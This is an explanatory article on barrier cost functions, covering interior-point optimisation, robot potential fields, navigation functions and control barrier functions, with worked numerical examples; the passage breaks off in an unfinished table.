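# Barrier costs: cost functions that rise to infinity at the edge of a safe set, and their use in constraining learned agents

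## What a barrier cost is and how its slope sets behaviour

A barrier cost is a cost function that stays finite inside an allowed region and grows without limit toward the region's edge, so no finite gain can offset the cost of reaching the edge. Mathematicians developed these functions in the 1950s and 1960s to solve optimisation problems with inequality constraints, and software for large planning problems still uses them. Researchers in robotics, control engineering and machine learning have since used them to keep a robot, a controller or a trained neural network away from conditions its designers want to rule out.

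The safe set is everything the designer allows, whether positions, behaviours or values of a network's parameters. The margin, h, is a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. A barrier cost is a function of h that rises to infinity as h falls to zero. The two standard choices are the log barrier, −ln h, and the inverse barrier, 1/h, which rises faster near the boundary.

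The designer multiplies the barrier cost by a positive number, the barrier weight w, and subtracts the result from the task reward, the score an agent earns for doing its job. The agent maximises the difference. The safe centre is the point where the barrier cost is lowest. The agent comes to rest at the settling point, where the slope of the task reward equals the slope of the weighted barrier cost. A one-variable case is enough to show how to find this point.

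### An agent on an interval

Suppose an agent chooses a position x between −1 and 1. If the margin is h = 1 − x², the log barrier is B(x) = −ln(1 − x²), which is zero at the centre, x = 0, and infinite at both ends. Its slope is 2x/(1 − x²), which equals 1/(1 − x) − 1/(1 + x). The first term is the push from the right-hand edge, and the second is the opposing push from the left-hand edge. Close to the right-hand edge, the second term is negligible compared with the first, so the slope is roughly one divided by the remaining distance.

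| Position x | Distance to edge | Cost B(x) | Slope of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.66 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.92 | 99.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.22 | 999.5 |

In the two right-hand columns, each time the agent gets ten times closer to the edge, the cost rises by only about 2.3 while the slope increases tenfold. A thousandth of a unit from the edge, the cost is still only about six. But an agent deciding whether to move further right weighs the reward from the next small step against the cost that step adds, which depends on the slope.

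Now add a task reward equal to x, so that every step to the right earns the same amount. The agent maximises x − wB(x). At the settling point the reward's slope, 1, equals the barrier's slope times its weight:

1 = 2wx/(1 − x²), or x² + 2wx − 1 = 0.

The root inside the interval is x = −w + √(w² + 1). A weight of 1 gives x = 0.414, a weight of 0.1 gives 0.905 and a weight of 0.01 gives 0.990. For small weights, the agent's distance from the edge is very nearly w.

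The same formula shows that an agent can settle too close to the edge even when the barrier works. If the reward is rx instead of x, the settling point depends only on the ratio w/r. With w = 1 and r = 1, the agent keeps a distance of 0.586 from the edge. If r rises to 1,000 and the barrier stays the same, the distance drops to 0.001. The agent is still inside the safe set, but an outward disturbance of a thousandth of a unit will push it out. The weight can therefore be judged only relative to the scale of the reward. The barrier outweighs any reward that stays bounded at the edge, but not one that rises to infinity there faster than the barrier does.

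The inverse barrier, shifted so that it too is zero at the centre, is 1/(1 − x²) − 1. It and the log barrier both have curvature 2 at x = 0, so they affect an agent near the middle in almost the same way. But the inverse barrier's slope is 2x/(1 − x²)², which is about 50 at x = 0.9, where the log barrier's is 9.5. With the inverse barrier, the settling point solves 2wx = (1 − x²)².

| Barrier weight w | Log barrier settles at | Distance kept | Inverse barrier settles at | Distance kept |
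|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.372 | 0.628 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.929 | 0.071 |

At w = 1 the two barriers keep the agent at nearly the same distance from the edge, because it settles where their slopes are similar. At w = 0.01 the inverse barrier keeps the agent seven times further away than the log barrier does. For small weights, the agent's distance under the inverse barrier is about √(w/2), so a designer has to cut the weight a hundredfold to bring the agent ten times closer. With the log barrier, a tenfold cut is enough. The inverse barrier is also less sensitive to a badly scaled reward. Once the agent is near the edge, a thousandfold increase in the reward's slope shrinks its distance by a factor of roughly thirty.

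A barrier's slope near the edge sets how far from the edge the agent stays, but its slope near the centre can also pull the agent away from a safe target. Suppose the target is well inside the interval, at x = 0.3, with reward −(x − 0.3)². With w = 0.1, the agent stops at 0.271 under the log barrier and 0.269 under the inverse barrier, almost the same place, although the two barriers kept it at very different distances from the edge earlier. If the log barrier's weight is raised to 1, the agent stops at 0.148, about halfway from the centre to the target, and so gives up performance even though the target was never dangerous.

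A designer can adjust the barrier's slopes near the edge and in the middle separately, because many margins describe the same safe set. With h = 1 − x⁸, the interval is unchanged and the log barrier's slope near the edge still follows the one-over-distance rule, but the cost is almost flat in the middle. At w = 0.1, an agent with the target at 0.3 reaches it to three decimal places, and an agent with the reward x settles at 0.925, a little closer to the edge than before. Another way to keep the barrier from pulling the agent off its target is recentring, which moves the barrier's minimum to a chosen point, such as the target itself.

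### Steps, penalties and prices

A barrier is one of several ways to attach a constraint to an objective. The most literal is a step function that costs zero inside the safe set and infinity outside. *Convex Optimization*, a standard textbook by Boyd and Vandenberghe, begins with this function because adding it to the objective leaves the best allowed point unchanged. The step has no slope inside the set, so in the interval, an agent with reward x moves all the way to x = 1 and stops on the boundary. A method that follows slopes also gets no information from the step before it crosses the boundary. The book treats the log barrier as a smooth approximation to the step that improves as the weight w falls. In the interval, the approximation is already close at w = 0.01, with the barrier nearly flat across most of the set and rising sharply near the edge.

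Unlike a barrier, a penalty acts only outside the safe set. The squared penalty in Toussaint's *Log Barrier Method* (2024) is zero wherever the constraint holds and grows with the square of the violation. If an agent's reward is x and it receives a penalty of c(x − 1)² for going past x = 1, it settles at x = 1 + 1/(2c), which is 1.1 for c = 5 and 1.01 for c = 50. A larger c brings the agent closer to the boundary, but it always settles outside because the penalty pushes back only when the constraint is violated. Penalties are finite everywhere, so a method can start from a forbidden point and work its way into the safe set. A barrier doesn't allow this because it is undefined outside the safe set. A relaxed barrier does, because it replaces the steep part near and beyond the boundary with a finite function, but it no longer rises to infinity at the boundary.

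The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight the agent's objective gives to each unit of margin. The agent maximises x + λ(1 − x²) and settles at x = 1/(2λ). A λ of exactly 0.5 puts it on the boundary, at x = 1. At λ = 0.4 it goes out to 1.25, and at λ = 1 it stays back at 0.5. The agent's safety therefore depends on finding the right λ. Methods that search for it by trial, raising λ when the constraint fails and lowering it when there is room, will pass through periods when λ is too low and the agent is outside the safe set. These violations may matter a good deal for a machine that is learning in the physical world, though they hardly matter in a numerical solver, where only the final answer is used.

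A log barrier sets such a multiplier automatically. Its slope with respect to the margin h is −w/h, so it acts like a multiplier of size w/h, which is small when the margin is large and grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero. As w falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, the multiplier at the settling point falls from 1.21 to 0.55 to 0.505, approaching the correct value of 0.5. The oldest and best-understood use of barriers relies on this convergence.

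### Lowering the weight in steps

Safety work uses a barrier to keep an agent at a distance from the edge. In mathematical optimisation that distance is an error, because the best solution usually lies on the boundary and a barrier with a fixed weight keeps the optimiser from reaching it. The interior-point method removes the error by lowering the weight in stages.

Starting with a tiny weight fails because the solver's first step lands far outside the interval. Solvers use Newton's method, which fits a parabola to the objective at the current point and jumps to the parabola's best point. At the centre with w = 0.01, the reward's slope is 1 and the barrier's weighted curvature is only 0.02, so the jump is 1/0.02 = 50 units long, in an interval of half-width 1. With w = 1, the same jump lands at 0.5, inside the interval and near the settling point at 0.414. Reducing the weight in stages works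 because each solution is a good starting point for the next, slightly harder problem. For example, if the weight is halved to 0.5 at 0.414, the next jump lands at 0.707, still inside, and a further jump lands at 0.638, close to the new settling point at 0.618.

The procedure in the textbook's chapter on *Interior-point methods* runs as follows:

1. Start from a point strictly inside the safe set, with a moderate weight.
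2. Find the settling point for that weight by Newton's method, shortening any jump that would leave the set.
3. Stop if the weight times the number of constraints is below the accuracy wanted.
4. Otherwise divide the weight by a fixed factor, typically 10 or 20, and return to step 2 from the point just found.

As w decreases, the settling points trace a curve called the central path. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe it with a mechanical analogy in which each constraint repels a particle while the objective pulls it steadily toward better values. For flat walls, the repelling force is one over the distance to the wall. The particle rests where the forces balance. Lowering w is equivalent to strengthening the pull, so it moves the resting point along the central path toward the best allowed point without ever touching a wall.

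Step 1 requires a point strictly inside the safe set. If none is known, finding one is a separate problem. The usual method is to add a slack variable s that loosens every constraint equally, choose s large enough that the starting point satisfies the loosened constraints, and then minimise s. If s falls below zero, the point reached is strictly inside the set. If the smallest possible s is above zero, no point satisfies all the constraints.

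The stopping rule in step 3 rests on a guarantee, and the proof is short enough to give in full. Let f be the reward and h₁ to hₘ the margins of m constraints, and suppose the problem is convex. Here that means that f and every margin are concave functions, hill-shaped with no second summit, so that any point where the slope vanishes is the highest point overall. At the settling point z the slopes balance:

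∇f(z) + Σ (w/hᵢ(z)) ∇hᵢ(z) = 0.

Write λᵢ for w/hᵢ(z), the price the barrier puts on constraint i at z, and hold these prices fixed. The balance equation then states that z is a flat point of the function L(x) = f(x) + Σ λᵢhᵢ(x). Since L is concave, z is its maximum. Take any other allowed point y. Its margins are zero or more and the prices are positive, so f(y) ≤ L(y). And L(y) ≤ L(z), because z is the maximum. At z each term λᵢhᵢ(z) is just w, so L(z) = f(z) + mw. Hence

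f(y) ≤ f(z) + mw for every allowed y.

With a log barrier, the settling point falls short of the best possible reward by at most the number of constraints times the barrier weight w. In the interval, with the single constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0, the bound at w = 0.1 is 0.1 and the actual shortfall is 0.095. The bound holds whatever the shapes of the constraints or the number of variables, because the size of the log barrier's slope times the margin is always exactly w. The inverse barrier lacks this property, and at w = 0.1 its shortfall is 0.222, more than twice the log barrier's bound.

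The proof uses convexity only once, to show that a flat point is the maximum. Without convexity, z may be a minor local maximum with a much higher one elsewhere in the safe set, and the bound on how much reward is lost to the barrier no longer holds. A neural network's reward is not concave in its parameters, so the bound does not apply to it. A barrier can still keep such a system inside its safe set, because that depends only on the cost going to infinity at the edge.

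The method is fast on convex problems. One of Boyd and Vandenberghe's examples has 50 variables and 100 linear constraints. With a sensible reduction factor, it takes a few dozen Newton steps to reduce the weight from 1, where the guaranteed gap is 100, to 10⁻⁸, where it is one millionth. When they varied the number of constraints from 10 to 1,000 on random problems, the number of steps grew very slowly.

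### From Frisch to Nesterov

The idea was out of favour for a long time. Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, traces it to an unpublished 1955 manuscript by the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who used the logarithm, and notes that Carroll proposed a different interior penalty in 1961. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed these suggestions into a theory. In their 1968 book, which covered general nonlinear problems, they proved that the settling points converge to the solution as the weight falls to zero. They saw that the method also applied to linear programming, where the reward and all the constraints are linear, but doubted that it could compete there with the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the boundary.

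Their software disappointed its users. Shanno blames the lack of a good rule for lowering the weight, trouble with non-convex objectives, and computers with too little memory for the large systems of equations. In the 1970s, newer techniques such as augmented Lagrangians, which combine a multiplier with a squared penalty, almost entirely replaced barrier methods, according to Margaret Wright's *The interior-point revolution in optimization* (2005).

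Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs unintentionally revived barrier methods. In 1984 he announced an algorithm for linear programming that moved through the interior of the allowed region. Its running time had a polynomial bound, so it would not grow exponentially with problem size even in the worst case, and he reported that it was far faster than simplex. According to Stephen Wright's *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025), the speed claims did not hold up at first, but they set off more than a decade of intense work. Within about a year, Margaret Wright and her colleagues had shown that, for a particular choice of weights, Karmarkar's algorithm was a special case of Fiacco and McCormick's log barrier. AT&T still patented the algorithm. Shanno, whose own group sold a rival program, recalls that calling the successor code a "barrier" method kept it outside the wording of the patent.

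Between 1988 and 1994, Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovskii explained which barriers work well and why. They identified a property of the logarithm, self-concordance, that limits how fast the curvature can change relative to the curvature itself. Roughly, a power of the second derivative bounds the third. When a barrier has this property, every interior point is surrounded by an ellipsoid inside the safe set, and Newton's method converges very fast near the settling point, within such an ellipsoid. If the solver lowers the weight by a controlled amount and takes a single Newton step, it is therefore guaranteed to stay close to the central path.

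The survey *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the result. Each barrier of this kind has a parameter ν, which for a linear program with the log barrier equals the number of constraints. The gap at weight w is at most νw. The number of Newton steps needed for a given accuracy grows with √ν times a logarithm, because each step can safely shrink the weight by a factor of about 1 + γ/√ν, where γ is a fixed constant. These are worst-case guarantees, and practical programs lower the weight much faster. Stephen Wright reports that nearly all interior-point software for linear programming now uses Mehrotra's version of the method, which updates the point and the shadow prices together.

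### What the wall surrounds

A solver moves one point through one set, so there is no doubt about what its barrier encloses. With a learning agent there is.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the expected total of rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes from Altman's 1999 work. Each step yields a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected cost under a limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained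 MDPs* (2025) allows several costs, each with its own limit. A cost can be 0 or 1 to mark whether a state is unsafe, or it can vary continuously with the distance to the boundary; *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows either.

An agent can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still sometimes do what the cost penalises. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, separates cumulative constraints, which cap the sum or mean of a cost, from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every time step. Suppose the agent in the interval example incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends outside the interval, and the average cost is limited to 0.15. An agent that spends one step in ten outside has an average cost of 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.05. A log barrier on that margin is only about 3.0. The barrier stays finite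 because the safe set here is a set of policies, which includes some that leave the interval.

Forbidding the act itself requires a margin that measures the state at each moment, as the distance 1 − x² did. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects this stricter reading with extremely safety-critical uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare, where the constraint should hold even while the agent is still learning. It is harder to design for, because the system must be able to evaluate the margin in every state. Randomness adds another difficulty. A learner that maximises expected reward responds to the average barrier cost over the states it visits, and the log barrier rises so slowly that this average can stay small. If noise scatters the agent evenly over the whole interval, right up to both edges, the average log barrier cost is only 0.61, while the average inverse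 barrier cost is infinite. The log barrier therefore permits close approaches that the inverse barrier does not when the agent's position is partly random.

The margin can also be defined by a training loss, the number that scores a network's errors on a batch of examples. The point that moves is then the network's list of parameters, and the safe set contains the parameter values that keep the loss below a limit. For example, a developer might require a model's average error on a collection of safety examples to stay under 0.2 while training improves something else. The barrier keeps the parameters in the safe set if each update is small enough not to jump across the limit and the computer's number format can represent the steep part of the cost. But because the limit applies to an average, a single answer can be very bad if the others are good enough to keep the average below it. The barrier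 also doesn't constrain the model's answers to inputs unlike the examples. It stops acting when training ends, because the parameters no longer change and the deployed model produces its answers without computing the barrier.

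## Repulsive potentials in robot navigation

Robot navigation is the clearest example of a barrier cost, with free space as the safe set and the robot's position as the moving point. Before the mid-1980s, researchers mostly treated collision avoidance as a planning problem. Software computed a safe path, and the motors then followed it. Planning was orders of magnitude slower than the robot's reactions, which limited what the robot could do among moving objects. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (Khatib, 1986) moved part of collision avoidance into the fast low-level controller that drives the motors.

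His controller assigns every position a number, the artificial potential, and pushes the robot downhill. The goal contributes a bowl, ½kd², where d is the distance to the goal and k a constant, so the pull toward the goal is kd. Each obstacle contributes a barrier cost:

U(h) = (w/2)(1/h − 1/h₀)² if h ≤ h₀, and 0 if h > h₀.

The margin h is the shortest distance to the obstacle's surface, and h₀ is a cut-off distance beyond which the obstacle has no effect. The force is minus the slope of U:

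F(h) = w(1/h − 1/h₀)/h², directed away from the obstacle.

With w = 1 and a cut-off of 1 metre, the force half a metre from the surface is (2 − 1)/0.25 = 4, and at a tenth of a metre it is (10 − 1)/0.01 = 900. Very close to the surface, the force grows as one over the cube of the distance, which is faster than with the log barrier or the inverse barrier. A pull a thousand times stronger therefore moves the settling point only about ten times closer to the surface.

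The cut-off keeps distant obstacles from pushing the robot off course. Because the bracket is squared, both the potential and its slope are zero at h₀, so the force starts smoothly. Khatib chooses h₀ based on the robot's speed and its ability to brake. An earlier version of his potential used the equation of the obstacle's surface instead of the distance to it. That version required less computation, but around an asymmetric obstacle the force reached much further on some sides than on others.

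Potentials add, so the controller can sum the forces from many obstacles on many points of an arm. Khatib also put barriers at the limits of each joint's travel. He ran the system on a PUMA 560, an industrial arm, with motor commands updated 225 times a second. The arm avoided moving obstacles, which the system tracked by camera.

The cut-off must be chosen carefully. In *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot travelling about 6 metres past two round obstacles, with both gains set to 1. The robot reached the goal with a cut-off of 1 or 0.25 metres, got stuck at 0.5 metres, and began to oscillate at 0.1 metres. The oscillation is easy to understand from the formula, because with h₀ = 0.1 the repulsive force climbs from zero to 4,000 as the robot moves five centimetres closer to an obstacle,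 while the pull toward the goal is at most about 6.

### Four faults on a fast robot

Khatib acknowledged that a robot in a cluttered space could come to rest before reaching its goal. In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (1991), Koren and Borenstein identified three more faults after extensive work with CARMEL, a 125-kilogram wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Their method divides the floor into 10-centimetre cells. Each occupied cell repels the robot with a force proportional to one over the squared distance, which is the slope of an inverse barrier, and the target attracts it with a constant force. They ran the experiments with the sonar off and entered the obstacles into the map by hand, so sensor noise cannot have caused the faults.

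The best-known fault is the trap, a local minimum of the summed potential where the goal's pull and the obstacle's push cancel. Whether the robot stays there depends on the obstacle's shape. Suppose both forces have size F, the goal is at distance D, and the robot is at distance h from the surface of a round obstacle of radius R. If the robot drifts sideways, the pull draws it back with a force of F/D per metre of drift, while the push drives it further out with a force of F/(R + h) per metre. A goal behind the obstacle is further away than the obstacle's centre, so D is larger than R + h, the outward force is stronger, and the robot slides around. A flat wall doesn't push the robot sideways, so the robot stays trapped. Inside a U-shaped obstacle, the side walls hold it in place even more firmly. Koren and Borenstein's remedy was to detect the trap and call a global path planner.

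CARMEL could also fail to pass between two close obstacles, such as door posts, even when it would fit. As the robot approaches the opening, the sideways pushes from the posts cancel and the backward pushes add up, so the summed potential has a hump in front of the gap. For two point-like posts a distance 2a apart, the backward force peaks at 0.77w/a², which is 0.77w for a 2-metre gap and 3.1w for a 1-metre gap. A robot pulled toward its target with a force of 2w gets through the wider gap but not the narrower one.

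The other two faults are oscillations, and they come from how quickly the slope of the potential changes. CARMEL steers in the direction of the total force. Near a wall, a small change in distance changes the push a great deal and swings the commanded direction. The steering motor responds with a lag of about 0.3 seconds, and the computer adds a sampling delay of 0.065 seconds. Koren and Borenstein derived a stability condition for a robot running almost parallel to a wall:

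N × V × (lag + delay) < 1,

where V is the speed and N is how far the commanded direction turns, in radians, per metre of approach. At top speed CARMEL covers 0.29 metres during the lag and delay, so N has to stay below about 3.4. Beside a wall that blocked its way to the target, the robot ran fairly straight until it met a break in the wall, and then swung from side to side. In a corridor the changes in push from the two walls add, and halving the width makes each of them eight times larger. After a step in one wall, CARMEL adjusted smoothly in a wide corridor. In a narrow one it oscillated and eventually collided.

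The robot could hit the wall despite the repulsion because the force law measures distance from the robot's centre, so the force is still finite when the robot's body touches the wall. Weakening the repulsion would have reduced the oscillations, but Koren and Borenstein had already set it to the minimum that let CARMEL avoid a small obstacle directly ahead at full speed. They gave up potential fields for a different method. They also warned that the oscillations go unnoticed in simulations and on slow robots, which is a fair criticism of much of the work that followed.

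Potential fields are still widely used. *GeoPF* (2025) attributes this to their simplicity and speed. It uses exact distances to planes, cubes and cylinders instead of the usual points and spheres, which make robots too cautious. *Repulsive Trajectory Modification and Conflict Resolution for Efficient Multi-Manipulator Motion Planning* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses Khatib's formula to push the planned paths of up to eight robot arms apart. A separate step then checks for collisions, so safety does not depend on the barrier alone.

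### Navigation functions

Elon Rimon and Daniel Koditschek were already at work on the trap problem when Koren and Borenstein published. They looked for a potential with no false minima at all. Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, define a navigation function by four properties:

- It is smooth throughout the free space.
- It has exactly one minimum, at the goal.
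- It equals 1 on every boundary and is lower everywhere inside.
- Wherever its slope is zero, its curvature is non-zero in every direction, so there are no flat shelves.

Their construction covers a round room containing separate round obstacles whose positions and sizes the robot knows exactly. Each obstacle's margin is the squared distance to its centre minus its squared radius, and the room's margin is its own squared radius minus the squared distance from the middle. Let H be the product of all the margins, and d the distance to the goal. The starting point is an infinite barrier,

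U = d²ᵏ/H,

which is zero at the goal and infinite on every wall. The whole number k is a tuning parameter.

Taking the logarithm of U and dividing by 2k gives ln d − (1/2k) ln H, which has the same minima as U. This is the cost ln d plus a log barrier with weight w = 1/(2k). Raising k therefore lowers the barrier weight and moves the points where pull and push cancel toward the walls. Rimon and Koditschek proved that, for k above some threshold, none of these points is a minimum, because beside a round obstacle there is always a sideways direction in which the cost decreases. The minimum at the goal stays there for every k, since ln d falls without limit at the goal. In Khatib's sum, by contrast, an obstacle within the cut-off distance of the goal shifts the minimum away from it.

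The next step squashes U into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ(U) = U/(1 + U). Values of 0, 1, 9 and 99 become 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and infinity becomes 1. Since σ always increases, a position with a lower U also has a lower σ(U), so the ordering of positions survives. The slope of σ(U) is the slope of U times 1/(1 + U)², a positive number, so the downhill direction is the same at every point and only the steepness changes. For the same reason minima stay minima. A final kth root restores the curvature at the goal, which a large k would otherwise flatten, and the result is

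φ = d²/(d²ᵏ + H)^(1/k).

A potential that stays finite at the walls can still prevent collisions. If a robot of unit mass with friction starts at rest where φ = 0.8, its kinetic energy plus φ starts at 0.8. Friction can only reduce this total, so the robot can't reach a wall, where φ alone is 1. A robot that starts out moving is also safe if its total is below 1. Because φ is 1 at every wall, the same limit covers every obstacle. The finite slope matters for hardware, because an infinite barrier would require unlimited force near contact, which no motor can supply. *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1992) presents a controller with bounded motor torque that avoids collisions and reaches the goal from almost every start. However, the energy argument assumes that the motors respond without lag, so it doesn't cover the oscillation that Koren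 and Borenstein found.

On a floor with obstacles, a smooth potential can guide a robot to its goal from almost every start, but not from all of them. If every start led smoothly to the goal, the motion would shrink the whole free space to a single point. A loop drawn around an obstacle cannot shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, so the motion must stall somewhere. Koditschek's *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions* had explored such topological limits in 1987. On a flat floor with M round obstacles, the number of minima minus the number of saddles plus the number of maxima must equal 1 − M, so a potential with one minimum has at least M saddles. A saddle is a point like a mountain pass, lower than its surroundings in one direction and higher in another. A robot comes to rest at a saddle only if it starts exactly on a line leading into it, and even then the slightest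 disturbance is enough to dislodge it.

The required size of k depends on the obstacles. Lang and Rimon (2026), in *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions*, extended the construction to cylinders and simulated a room of 5-metre radius with ten obstacles. The robot got trapped from three starting points with k = 9 and from none with k = 11. With a truss made of 36 pieces, the robot got trapped from all 100 starting points with k = 10 but got through with k = 40. When they merged the 36 pieces into one obstacle with a single margin, k = 10 was enough.

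A large k can slow the robot, because it flattens φ toward 1 wherever the robot is more than one unit from the goal. In the ten-obstacle room, some runs took over 900 seconds. When Lang and Rimon took the root before squashing instead of after, giving d²/(d² + H^(1/k)), every run finished within 80 seconds. But for k above 1, the slope of this version is infinite at the walls, so the motor force is no longer bounded.

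The method is harder to apply outside round rooms. Koditschek and Rimon (1990) showed in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* that a navigation function for a round room carries over to any space that can be smoothly deformed into that room. Smooth navigation functions exist for every smooth space, but according to *Conformal Navigation Transformations with Application to Robot Navigation in Complex Workspaces* (2022), there was still no efficient general way to construct one. Jointed arms are harder still. The construction needs explicit shapes, but according to LaValle's textbook section *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*, the forbidden combinations of joint angles are known only implicitly.

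### What squashing costs

Squashing preserves the ordering of positions only while the potential is the robot's whole objective. Suppose a designer adds a reward of r for each unit the robot moves toward a wall. With the inverse barrier w/h, where h is the distance to the wall, the robot settles at h = √(w/r). Squashing 1/h to 1/(1 + h) moves that point one unit closer, to √(w/r) − 1. The slope of the squashed cost w/(1 + h) is never steeper than w, so if r is at least w, the robot goes all the way to the wall.

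| Reward slope r (w = 1) | Distance kept, infinite barrier | Distance kept, squashed barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 |

A squashed barrier with weight w never costs more than w, so a reward larger than w at the boundary makes contact worthwhile, whereas no finite reward can outweigh an infinite barrier. The designer of a squashed barrier therefore has to know the largest possible reward in advance and set w above it. The same weakness appears when an agent weighs uncertain outcomes by their average. A 1 per cent chance of contact adds at most 0.01w to the average cost under a squashed barrier, but makes the average cost infinite under an infinite one.

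A designer can keep the reward from outweighing the barrier by combining the two first and then squashing the result. Work on navigation functions does this by replacing the squared distance in U with another convex (bowl-shaped) cost. The wall then stays at 1, above every point in the free space, however steep the new cost is. But the robot can still get trapped. *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) reports that the construction fails when obstacles are wide compared with the level curves of the cost, the lines along which it is constant. The level curves of an elongated cost bend sharply at their narrow ends. If they bend more sharply than the surface of an obstacle there, moving sideways along the obstacle raises the cost, and the robot gets stuck as it would behind a flat wall.

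## Barrier functions in feedback control

A navigation function keeps a robot off the walls because friction can only lower the robot's total energy. Control engineers apply the same argument to aircraft and robot arms, using other quantities in place of energy. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the controller keeps that number from rising. A barrier Lyapunov function also goes to infinity at the limits of the safe set. *Barrier Lyapunov functions for the control of output-constrained nonlinear systems* (Tee, Tay and Ge, 2009) used such functions to hold a system's output within fixed limits. *On unified asymmetric barrier Lyapunov functions* (Rayabagi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) traces the logarithmic version to earlier work that capped the velocity in an idealised model of an aircraft.

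### Keeping an error within its limit

Let z be the error, meaning the gap between the system's output and its target, and let k be the limit the designer sets on it. The standard function is

V = ½ ln(k²/(k² − z²)).

With the margin h = 1 − z²/k², this is a log barrier with weight ½. If V never rises above its starting value V(0), then k²/(k² − z²) is at most exp(2V(0)). Rearranging gives k² − z² ≥ k² exp(−2V(0)), and hence

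|z| ≤ k√(1 − exp(−2V(0))).

If the system starts inside the limit, V(0) is finite and the bound is less than k. The proof also requires continuous time. An error that changes continuously must pass through values at which V exceeds V(0) before it can get past k, but in discrete time the error can jump over those values.

The controller must also have enough force to stop V from rising. Take a body of mass 1 with position error z, velocity v and limit k = 1, and add its kinetic energy to V:

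V = ½ ln(1/(1 − z²)) + ½v².

Under a force u, V changes at the rate v(z/(1 − z²) + u). The choice u = −z/(1 − z²) − cv makes this rate −cv², which is never positive. The first part of u is the log barrier's push toward the centre, and the second part is friction. Because kinetic energy is never negative, the logarithmic term alone also stays below V(0), so the bound on z still holds. For a body that starts at the centre, it gives:

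| Initial speed | Error stays below | Largest push the barrier may have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.795 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.991 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.99994 | 8,100 |

Tripling the speed multiplies the force by more than 3,000. A real motor saturates long before that, and V can then rise. The general result that Rayabagi and colleagues restate assumes that the system starts inside the limits, that time is continuous, and that V never increases anywhere in the safe set. The result doesn't cap the force, so the designer has to check separately that the motors can deliver what is needed.

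When the upper and lower limits differ, engineers have usually joined two log barriers with a switch at zero error. The join is smooth only to a limited order, and complex systems need a higher order. Rayabagi and colleagues avoid the switch. For an error x between −a and b, they use

V = a ln(a/(a + x)) + b ln(b/(b − x)).

The sum of two equally weighted log barriers has its minimum midway between the limits, at x = 1 for limits of −1 and 3. Weighting each barrier by the size of its limit moves the minimum to zero error, which is a simple case of recentring. Robot controllers still use the symmetric form. *Adaptive Artificial Time-Delay Control with Barrier Lyapunov Constraints for Euler-Lagrange Robots* (2026), for example, adds log barriers on the position and velocity errors of every joint.

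Barrier Lyapunov functions can also keep the inputs to a controller's neural network in the region where its estimates are reliable. When engineers don't know a machine's dynamics exactly, they can train a network to estimate the unknown part while the machine runs. The theory guarantees a good estimate only on a bounded region of inputs. If the state leaves that region, the estimate may be badly wrong, and the resulting force may push the state further out. According to *Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation* (2025), many designs assumed that the inputs would stay in such a region. Ren, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive neural control for output feedback nonlinear systems*, instead used a barrier Lyapunov function to keep them in a region chosen in advance.

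The network's estimate is never perfect, so V may rise slightly near the target. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) gives a weaker condition under which the proof still holds: V changes at a rate of at most −pV + q, for positive constants p and q. V then falls whenever it is above q/p, so it never exceeds the larger of V(0) and q/p, and the error stays inside its limit. The barrier constrains the machine's state but not the network's parameters.

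### Control barrier functions

Safety doesn't require V never to rise. Applied to the gap between two cars, that rule would forbid the rear car to close the gap at all, even from a hundred metres away. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed it in two ways. Their reciprocal form uses a barrier B that goes to infinity at the boundary, such as 1/h, and lets it rise at a limited rate. Writing Ḃ and ḣ for the rates at which B and h change over time, the condition is

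Ḃ ≤ γ/B,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary B is small and may grow quickly. Near the boundary the permitted growth falls toward zero, so B never reaches infinity in finite time. The zeroing form drops B and works with the margin itself:

ḣ ≥ −γh.

The margin h can shrink at a rate at most proportional to its current value, so it never falls below h(0)exp(−γt). In both conditions, the right-hand side can instead depend on h through another increasing function that is zero at h = 0.

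In the interval example, suppose the controller sets the agent's velocity directly. With h = 1 − x² and γ = 1, the zeroing condition limits the outward speed to h/(2x) in the right half of the interval. The reciprocal condition with B = 1/h limits it to h³/(2x).

| Position x | Highest outward speed, zeroing form | Highest outward speed, reciprocal form |
|---|---|---|
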